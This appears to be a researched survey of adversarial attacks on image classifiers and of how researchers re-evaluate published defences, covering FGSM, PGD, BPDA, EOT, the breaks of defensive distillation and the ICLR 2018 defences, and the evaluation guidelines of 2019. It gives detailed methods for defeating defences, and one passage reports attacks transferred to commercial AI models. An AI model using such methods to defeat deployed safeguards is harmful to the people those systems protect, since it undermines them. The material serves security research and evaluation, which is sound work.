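# Which adversarial defences are worth attacking: how researchers sort robustness claims before trying to break them

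## What a robustness claim says and what it takes to test one

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most early work concerned image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The pattern changed each colour value by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can store. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records that GoogLeNet then labelled the photograph "gibbon".

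Adversarial defences are models, training methods or added components meant to keep a system's outputs correct under attack. Researchers usually publish a defence with a robustness claim, which states how well the defence withstands attack and under what conditions.

### The parts of a claim

Those conditions form the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Researchers usually make the harshest assumption about knowledge, which is a white-box attacker who has the model's design and weights. This attacker can compute the model's gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. The attacker wants either any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a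 model that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones, which is why defenders mostly test against untargeted attacks.

A robustness claim needs a numerical limit on what the attacker may change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define a set of allowed perturbations around each image, and the usual choice limits the change to each colour value separately. A digital image normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A bound of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each whole number by up to eight, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all the values at once. An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that is commonly used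 for testing, has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values to adjust.

This is an L∞ bound, which limits only the largest single change. An L2 bound instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, treating each image as a point in space. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared models under four common settings: L∞ 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, L∞ 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

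Researchers then report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity researchers want to know as the probability that the model labels an image correctly and that no allowed change alters the label. Nobody can compute this probability for most networks. An attack may miss a harmful change, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on it.

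Clean accuracy can be far higher than robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. As of April 2026, its best entry had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

### Two attacks

The simplest way to produce such figures is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda:

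x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights and ε is the bound on the change to each input value. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each input value. The attacker uses only the sign of each slope and changes every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

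An image has two grey pixels with values 153 and 102, or 0.6 and 0.4 on the 0–1 scale. A small linear classifier computes the score s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 0.2 and outputs "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Here the score is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0.2 = 0.2, so the classifier correctly outputs "cat". With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the slopes are about −1.8 for the first pixel and +2.7 for the second, so darkening the first or brightening the second raises the loss. With ε = 8/255, the attacker shifts each pixel by 8 levels in the direction that raises the loss, to 145 and 110. The new score is about 4 × 0.569 − 6 × 0.431 + 0.2 = −0.11, and the output changes to "dog".

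The score fell by ε × (4 + 6), or 0.31. In a CIFAR-10 image, weights averaging only about 0.003 in size would produce the same fall, because 3,072 small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues took this accumulation to be the main reason adversarial examples exist. For a linear model like this one, FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. Their linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and one FGSM step with a large ε of 0.25 raised that to 99%.

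Deep networks are not linear. Their slopes change as the image moves, and one long step can overshoot. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM's design aim was speed and that it does not look for the best possible attack, so surviving it means little. The usual remedy is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many short steps and computes the slopes afresh at each one:

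xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any value outside the bound back to its edge. In the two-pixel case with α = 2/255, an attack starting from the original image moves the pixels to 151 and 104, then 149 and 106, then 147 and 108, where the label flips. The fourth step reaches 145 and 110, after which the projection cancels every further move. In practice the attacker usually starts from a random point inside the bound.

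Mądry and colleagues trained a single CIFAR-10 model and attacked it at 8/255, and their results show how much the extra steps matter. The model's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. RobustBench now lists their work at 44.04%. If they had stopped at FGSM, they would have honestly reported a figure more than ten points too high.

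### Why a failed attack proves little

A model is robust on an image if no allowed change to the image makes the model mislabel it. One harmful change is enough to refute such a claim, and it is easy to check by running the model on the altered image, reading the label and measuring the distance from the original. Published claims are percentages over many images, so breaking one takes an attack that stays within the claimed threat model and pushes performance well below the claimed figure. An attack that does this refutes the claim, but a failed attack doesn't confirm it, because a different attack might still succeed.

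At 8/255 each colour value has up to 17 possible settings, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. PGD tries perhaps a thousand of them. Random guessing works very poorly in a space this large. If all the weights of a linear model have the same size, pushing each of 3,072 values up or down at random typically moves the score about 55 times less than pushing each in the right direction. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, interviewed in Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* while at Google DeepMind, said that deep networks behave similarly. Someone who searches in random directions may travel far without changing the label, even though a very short path to a wrong label exists.

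An attack can fail even when the defence isn't robust. The attacker may have used too few steps or a bad step size, or the defence may have made the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking.

Failed attacks are still useful evidence. Carlini made a comparison with cryptography, where people trust the AES cipher because the community has spent twenty years trying to break it and has largely failed. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the attackers tried and whether their methods suited the target.

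### The attacker moves second

The order of play makes things worse for the defender, who has to settle on a method and publish it before the attacker begins. Carlini thought it would be hard to write down one attack that works against every possible defence. He never has to. He needs an attack on the one defence in front of him, can spend six months on it, and can use whatever the field has learned since the defence appeared, while the defender often has no way to revise it. (The order can reverse. Someone who plants bad data on the internet in the hope of corrupting a future model must act before the developer chooses a defence.)

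A static evaluation runs a fixed set of existing attacks, so it tests a defence against an opponent who has never seen it. The real test is an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works.

MeanSparse, an entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, is a small example. Its designers added an operation to a model that was already fairly robust. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the model had 75.28% robust accuracy, which would be the best figure on the leaderboard. A further attack lowered this to 73.10% using a known technique for components with awkward gradients, in which the attacker replaces the component with a similar, better-behaved function when computing gradients. The drop was only about two points, but it cost MeanSparse first place. Bunzel, working from the AutoAttack figures, still names it the most robust model.

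Adaptive attacks take up researchers' time. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody can automate them, because each defence needs its own adjustments.

### What a score means to an attacker

Even if a claim of 70% robust accuracy holds up under all this, an attacker who tries four times will probably succeed at least once, as Carlini pointed out. Each attempt fails with probability 0.7, so all four fail with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%, which leaves about a 76% chance that at least one succeeds.

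The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the next one's chance of success. That is reasonable if the attacker can use any of several unrelated images, but wrong if they need the model to misread one particular image. The model either has an adversarial example near that image or it doesn't, so running the same attack four times helps little. The 30% also includes images that the model gets wrong without an attack. About 79% of the images that the leaderboard's top entry labels correctly survive attack, and four independent attempts on such images would succeed at least once about 62% of the time.

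By the standards of computer security, 70% robust accuracy is dreadful. Carlini compared it to a malware detector that misses one sample in four. Robust accuracy would have to be about 99.75% to limit an attacker with four independent tries to a 1% chance of success. He still called 70% a remarkable achievement compared with the 0% of an undefended model, and both judgements seem fair.

### Adversarial training and certified defences

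Most of that progress comes from adversarial training, which in Carlini's view is the basis of the best defences available. During training, the developer generates adversarial examples against the current model, trains on them with their correct labels, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a two-layer problem, min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the inner maximum is an attack within the allowed set S and the outer minimum adjusts the weights against it. A network trained against a weak inner attack may not resist stronger ones. Networks that they trained on FGSM examples at large bounds showed no robustness to PGD. Even a strong attack only approximates the inner maximum, so the method doesn't guarantee robustness. It also lowers clean accuracy. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, Bunzel found an average clean accuracy of 87.5%, about 7.6 points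 below ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. On ImageNet, with half the bound, average robust accuracy was 46.7%. Commercial systems are vulnerable too. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on public image models and fed the results to six commercial AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Without access to the commercial models' weights, they achieved success rates of 22% to 100% in two families of attack.

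Certified defences prove that no harmful change exists within a stated bound on a given image, rather than searching for one. Brau and colleagues describe three routes. Formal verification uses a solver to check the network, but getting exact answers is impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. It takes a lot of computation, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. The third route limits the network's scores to changing at most L times as fast as its input. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin M, no change of L2 length below M / (L√2) can alter the label. With L = 1 and M = 0.2, this radius is about 0.141, or 36/255. At this radius, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, with 92.7% clean accuracy. On ImageNet they certified 41.2%, with 57.0% clean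 accuracy, and only 22.4% at radius 1.

A certified figure is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. The 81.7% isn't comparable with the leaderboard's 73.71%, because an attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, some twelve times the certified radius. One older RobustBench entry has both figures for the same bound. A proof covers 32.24% of images and the model still classifies 32.64% correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%. According to Brau and colleagues, no one has yet certified a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

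Where a proof exists, attacking a defence inside the proven bound is wasted effort unless the proof or the code contains a mistake. Only an attack can test a claim that no proof covers, and few people are practised at building one. Carlini thought that papers he had co-written had probably broken more image-classifier defences than everyone else's papers combined. The literature on attacks and defences runs to thousands of papers, so the few experts have to choose which claims to test first.

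## 2016–2018: the first large re-evaluations and the warning signs they left

Defensive distillation was an attractive early target because few defences of the time had better published results. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and others named it and adversarial training as the two defences that had been most successful in experiments until then. Defensive distillation failed for a reason unrelated to its designers' explanation of why it worked.

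### Defensive distillation

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more equal. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image. An untidy 7 might get the label "60% seven, 40% one". They then trained a second network of the same design on these graded labels, at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1.

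They expected the graded labels to stop the network from fitting individual training images too closely, making it a smoother function whose output changes little when the image changes a little. To test this, they used an attack called JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and made 900 attempts on each model. Distillation cut the attack success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped FGSM.

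That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They first examined why the existing attack failed. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At temperature 1, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided.

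If an ordinary network gives two classes the logits 5 and 0, the softmax assigns the second class a probability of about 0.7%. If the logits are 500 and 0, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers that these networks use can't represent anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. The gradient of the loss is a multiple of this probability, so it becomes zero too, and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the network still assigns the same labels and has the same adversarial examples.

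The remedy was to divide the logits by T again before computing gradients. With this and two smaller adjustments, Carlini and Wagner got the distilled MNIST network to output a label of their choice on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they raised the success rate to 100% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an attack that works on the logits directly. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the average distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Dividing the logits by T didn't make FGSM work, and they couldn't explain why.

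Attackers could also get around the zero gradients through transfer, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and others trained a substitute network on the distilled model's outputs and ran FGSM on the substitute. These images fooled the distilled model at every temperature they tried, although FGSM failed when run directly on that model. They called defences of this kind gradient masking. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states more generally that transfer attacks can evade any defence that hampers the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's errors. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), distillation's designers accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based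 Adversarial Attacks* (2017), also broke distillation, using only the model's final label.

Papernot and colleagues explained defensive distillation in terms of smoothness and learning theory, but the robustness they measured came from rounding in computer arithmetic. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that a defence works for the stated reason, or at all. In the original paper, the number of CIFAR-10 test images with average gradients smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 out of 10,000 without distillation to 7,908 with distillation at temperature 100. Papernot and colleagues took this as a reduction in sensitivity by a factor of up to 10³⁰. But the share of pixels that the attack had to change on MNIST rose only from 1.55% to 14.08%, a factor of nine. If the gradients had reflected how the model behaved around an image, the required change should have grown far more.

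The older attacks were hard to repair because they relied on special rules for choosing pixels. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) thought the original paper's main achievement was insisting that attacks be based on gradient descent. He argued that attackers who use all their cleverness on the basic method have none left for adapting it to a defence. He also thought the paper's own attack was too complicated and that plain PGD was better.

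### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to label adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Carlini and Wagner chose the papers by date so that nobody could accuse them of picking the weakest.

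They attacked each detector as someone unaware of it, as someone with full knowledge of it, and as someone who knew the method but didn't have the trained detector. Their basic attack looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image, and ℓ is small when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label. The constant c balances the two. To evade a detector too, the attacker has to change ℓ, or the function it works on, so that a low value also means the detector accepts the image. The table lists the change made for each method. Distances are average L2 distances to an adversarial example, and the baseline for an undefended MNIST network is 2.05.

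| What the detector does | What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an eleventh class for adversarial images | Nothing except the target: attacked the retrained network | 100% success; MNIST distance 2.26 |
| Uses a second network to judge the image | Merged classifier and detector into one function | 100% success; MNIST distance 2.31 |
| Uses a second network to judge the classifier's inner layers | Same merged function | Evaded; CIFAR-10 distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
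| Looks for unusual weight on the image's minor components | Altered only the major components | Evaded |
| Classifies from the major components alone | Attacked the reduced model directly | Easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network |
| Checks the components of inner layers | No change needed | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms |
| Runs a statistical test on a whole set of images | No change needed | Failed to detect sets of 100 adversarial images |
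| Measures how typical the inner-layer values are | Added a penalty for untypical values | MNIST distance 3.81; useless on CIFAR-10 |
| Compares answers from randomly altered copies of the network | Averaged ℓ over many fixed copies | 98% success; MNIST distance 3.68; CIFAR-10 distance five times larger |
| Blurs the image before classifying it | Treated the blur as one more layer | No increase in distance |

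The merged function lets an attacker target the classifier and the detector at the same time. It copies the classifier's ten logits and adds an eleventh, equal to (D + 1) times the largest of them, where D is positive when the detector flags the image. If the largest logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the eleventh logit is 12 and the function outputs "adversarial". If D is −0.25, the eleventh logit is 6 and the function outputs the classifier's original label. Any image that makes this function output the attacker's label therefore fools both.

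Carlini and Wagner first tried a merged function of this kind on the detector with randomly altered copies, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Its uncertainty measure depended on probabilities, which vary by orders of magnitude, so no single value of c could balance the two terms. They solved this by averaging ℓ over many fixed copies. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. They considered this detector the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken, although the adversarial CIFAR-10 images still looked normal to people.

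Another detector relied on an artefact of MNIST. It used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Adversarial MNIST digits had unusually large weights on the last patterns. These patterns lie mostly on the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST but which attacks brighten slightly. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could evade the detector on MNIST by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

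Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know the detectors existed. The designers had mostly relied on two simple attacks, FGSM and JSMA. One detector that caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks caught 81% from Carlini and Wagner's attack, while raising false alarms on 28% of natural images. The designers of seven of the ten hadn't released their code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked, so the pair had to rebuild those defences before testing them. Tramèr and colleagues later estimated that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2017 was close to zero.

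These results didn't show that detection was impossible, and Carlini and Wagner thought randomisation was the most promising direction. (Later proofs relate detecting adversarial examples to classifying them correctly, which helps explain why detectors were no easier to build.)

### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used a stricter selection rule. They took all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two defences with proofs and one whose designers claimed only black-box robustness, meaning robustness to an attacker who can't see inside the model. (In a talk on the paper, Athalye and colleagues counted thirteen defence papers, one more than this total.) One of the nine was a detection method that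 its designers hadn't intended as a defence.

Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six to between 0% and 9% within the bounds their designers had chosen, and reduced the seventh's from 96% to 55%. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design rather than learned by the network in training, and they distinguished three causes.

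#### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or points the wrong way, often because the defence contains a step such as rounding. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defence but uses a smooth substitute for the awkward step when computing gradients. If the defence applies a step g before a classifier f, and g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat g as if it returned its input unchanged:

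∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The earlier two-pixel cat-or-dog classifier has the score s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 0.2, and its pixels are 153 and 102, or 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a defender rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before classifying, a small change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the slopes are zero and PGD never changes the pixels.

With BPDA, the attacker computes the score with rounding, gets 0.2, and then ignores the rounding when computing slopes, so PGD moves as it did without the defence. Three steps of 2/255 take the pixels to 147 and 108, but the score stays at 0.2 because the values still round to 0.60 and 0.40. The fourth step reaches 145 and 110, or 0.569 and 0.431, which round to 0.55 and 0.45. The score becomes 4 × 0.55 − 6 × 0.45 + 0.2 = −0.3, and the output is "dog". The attacker has stayed within the 8/255 bound,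 and the rounding has made the error larger, since the score would be −0.11 without it.

BPDA works better when it runs the real defence on the forward pass and uses the substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

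One of the defences they broke this way was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers had reported 50% accuracy at a bound of 0.031, about 8/255, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The designers had trained the model against their own attack, which was too weak to prepare it for BPDA.

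Under attack, a defence that used image transformations, including JPEG compression and rebuilding an image from patches of clean ones, fell from over 60% accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. A detection method compared an image with its nearest neighbours inside the network. Gradients were unreliable for attacking it because the neighbours change as the image is altered. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as natural, compared with 98% of untouched images.

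#### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make random choices each time they run, so the gradient from a single run may say little about the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages many runs. Athalye and others had developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make adversarial examples that still work when the camera angle changes. If t is a random transformation that the defence draws from a distribution T, the attacker uses

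∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

where t₁ to tₙ are separate draws. Suppose the true average slope for one pixel is +0.2, but single draws scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the right sign about 58% of the time, the average of ten draws about 74%, and the average of a hundred about 98%.

One ICLR defence randomly resized each ImageNet picture and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger black frame, giving about 12,500 possible arrangements. Its designers had attacked a small fixed group of arrangements, which left 32.8% accuracy, and described an attack over a much larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which samples only enough arrangements to estimate the average gradient. This reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful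 only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) switches off random neurons and tends to keep the most active ones. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step and reported 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they had attacked a faulty copy. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explained that SAP averages its output over many runs. Carlini had left out this averaging when he rebuilt the defence, and then had to double a setting to restore clean accuracy. On a correct version, the 2018 attack failed on most images even after 10,000 steps, and the designers' figure held.

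Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of gradient masking. The direct attack produced the label they wanted on fewer than 50% of images, while adversarial examples made for the undefended network succeeded on 70%. They therefore kept the random pruning in the forward pass and took gradients from the undefended network, a form of BPDA. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the 2018 verdict was right even though the evidence for it was wrong. They found the mistake only because both teams had published their code, and they thought the changed setting should have alerted Carlini in 2018. Claimed breaks also need checking, especially when the attackers have rebuilt the defence themselves.

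#### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Other defences run a long computation before classifying. Differentiating through hundreds of repeated operations multiplies hundreds of factors, and the product can become enormous or shrink to almost nothing. For example, two hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to less than one billionth.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN try to replace a suspicious image with a similar one that looks more like the training data. PixelDefend dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid that computation and cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

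Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. It searches for the z whose image is closest to the input and classifies that image instead. The attacker can use reparameterisation, which means searching over z directly for an image G(z) that is close to the original but gets the wrong label. The gradient passes through G only once, so it neither explodes nor vanishes. A perfect version of the defence would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can produce it. Athalye and colleagues found such images for every MNIST digit they attacked.

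However, the real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly and often moved these images to harmless ones nearby. BPDA then succeeded only 45% of the time, leaving accuracy at 55%, which is why this defence counts as partly broken. Carlini posed breaking the rest as an open challenge. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues met this challenge in the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* by searching over z and averaging over random noise around the generated image. Their attack cut accuracy to 3% under the same limit on the size of the change, so the earlier 55% had reflected the limits of the 2018 attack.

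#### Why two defences stood

Both surviving defences trained their models on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031. Attacks on it often succeeded, but no more often than its designers had reported, and the designers had already run all the tests for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommended.

Cascade adversarial training generates adversarial examples on one model and adds them to the training data of a second. It withstood re-evaluation largely because its designers claimed little for it. They had run a strong iterative attack themselves and reported 16% accuracy at a bound of 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' method kept over 70%. A weak defence can therefore withstand re-evaluation if the claims made for it are accurate.

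### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest gradient masking. Each should be impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly. Several had appeared in the defence designers' own papers, so an attacker deciding what to test could have found them without running any code.

One-step attacks such as FGSM shouldn't beat iterated attacks such as PGD. An iterated attack could begin with FGSM's single long step and keep the most damaging image it finds, so the best iterated attack is at least as strong. If PGD does worse than FGSM, it has probably got stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, although more damaging images exist elsewhere within the bound.

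Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats white-box attacks. This shouldn't happen, because a white-box attacker can ignore the extra information and run any black-box attack. Distillation showed this sign when the substitute network succeeded and direct FGSM failed. Thermometer encoding's designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but adversarial examples from another model reduced it to 67%.

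If an attacker can change an image without limit, the attack should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog that the classifier labels correctly. Defense-GAN reported an attack with no limit that fooled its strongest model less than 5% of the time, so that figure couldn't describe the model's robustness.

If random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, the gradient attack is at fault. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the bound. If even one works, adversarial examples probably make up something like one in 100,000 of the allowed changes, which is a very large share in a space with thousands of dimensions. Random sampling is also very inefficient, so a working gradient attack should have found an adversarial example first.

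Finally, a larger bound should make an attack more successful. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the bound grows, and it must eventually reach zero. If measured accuracy rises instead, the attack has missed adversarial examples that it found at a smaller bound. If measured accuracy levels off well above zero over a wide range of bounds, that suggests the attack has stalled, though this is weaker evidence.

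A warning sign shows that a reported figure is probably too high, but not by how much. For example, thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed a clear warning sign but still had 30% accuracy under the stronger attack.

### Why the absence of signs doesn't clear a defence

All five signs come from comparing one attack with another, so they appear only if one attack exposes the other's failure. If a defender builds a poor substitute model, the black-box attack will fail along with the white-box one and nothing will look wrong. Random search finds only common adversarial examples. An attack can improve steadily as the bound grows, reach 100% success with no bound, and still miss many adversarial examples at the bound the defender claims. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case.

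Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model is a mild example. Seven steps of PGD lowered its accuracy more than FGSM did, as expected, but twenty steps lowered it by another four points. Comparing the seven-step result with FGSM did not reveal this further drop.

Reporting average accuracy separately for each attack can also hide failures. If two attacks each fool the model on half the images, and the halves don't overlap, robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but 0% against both. Athalye and colleagues therefore asked evaluators to count an image as robust only if it survives every attack they try.

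The warning signs also do little to show whether the attacker has chosen the right objective, which was the problem with the first attempt to break the randomised detector in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that about a third of defences in 2018 had faced an adaptive attack. Written guidelines followed in 2019, and designers of later defences ran many more of these checks before publishing.

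## 2019–2020: written guidelines and thirteen defences that failed despite them

Surviving older attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, illustrated this with a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which anyone can break by moving the letters back. Moving them 14 places instead stops that exact attack, but the attacker only has to change one number. By 2018 there were more than 200 papers on defences, and Carlini estimated that well over half of them already offered protection against attackers who used only existing methods, so another such paper would add little.

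### What the 2019 guidelines ask of a defence paper

In February 2019, Carlini and eight others expanded this advice into a set of guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). The group included Papernot, who had helped design defensive distillation, and Mądry, whose adversarially trained model had withstood the 2018 attacks. Under the guidelines, designers should begin with a precise threat model, because nobody can refute a claim that doesn't specify what the attacker may do. They should also assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They may keep a small secret if they can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the model can't work it out. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual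 one.

Attackers also have to stay within the threat model. An attacker who succeeds with a kind of change the threat model doesn't cover has learned something useful but hasn't broken the defence.

Designers should then switch sides and try as hard as they can to break their own work. Carlini and colleagues consider this the most important part of any defence paper, and they think running existing attacks at their default settings has very limited value. (Carlini and Wagner had tested detectors in 2017 against an attacker unaware of them, only to show how weak some detectors were. Later designers cited that test to justify assuming such an attacker, and the pair now regretted not having ruled this out.)

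An attack can also fail because of a mistake in the attack, so the guidelines include ways to test it. Designers can run a new attack on a defence already known to be broken, or remove the defence and check that the attack then succeeds. If a defence uses randomness, they can fix the random choices, make sure the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness. Designers should also release their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them.

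### Checks a reader can make from the paper alone

Some reported figures are impossible. On the 0–1 scale, an L∞ bound of 0.5 lets an attacker set every colour value to 0.5, which turns every picture into the same grey square. The model has to give that square a single label. With ten equally common classes, that label is right for 10% of the pictures, so no model can have robust accuracy above 10% at this bound. One paper at a leading conference reported nearly 40%. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar digit with another label is less than 9, so attackers can't typically need a larger change than that.

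The attack settings also help readers judge a defence. At a bound of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet may need as many as 1,000 steps before they stop improving, so a designer who used only ten should explain why. If an attack has run for enough steps, doubling the number shouldn't make it more successful. Readers should be wary if the designers tested a model only with the attack they had trained it against, since the model may have learned to defeat that attack alone. A long table of attacks can also mislead, because some attacks are nearly the same. The Basic Iterative Method, for example, is almost the same as PGD without the random starting point, so running both adds little.

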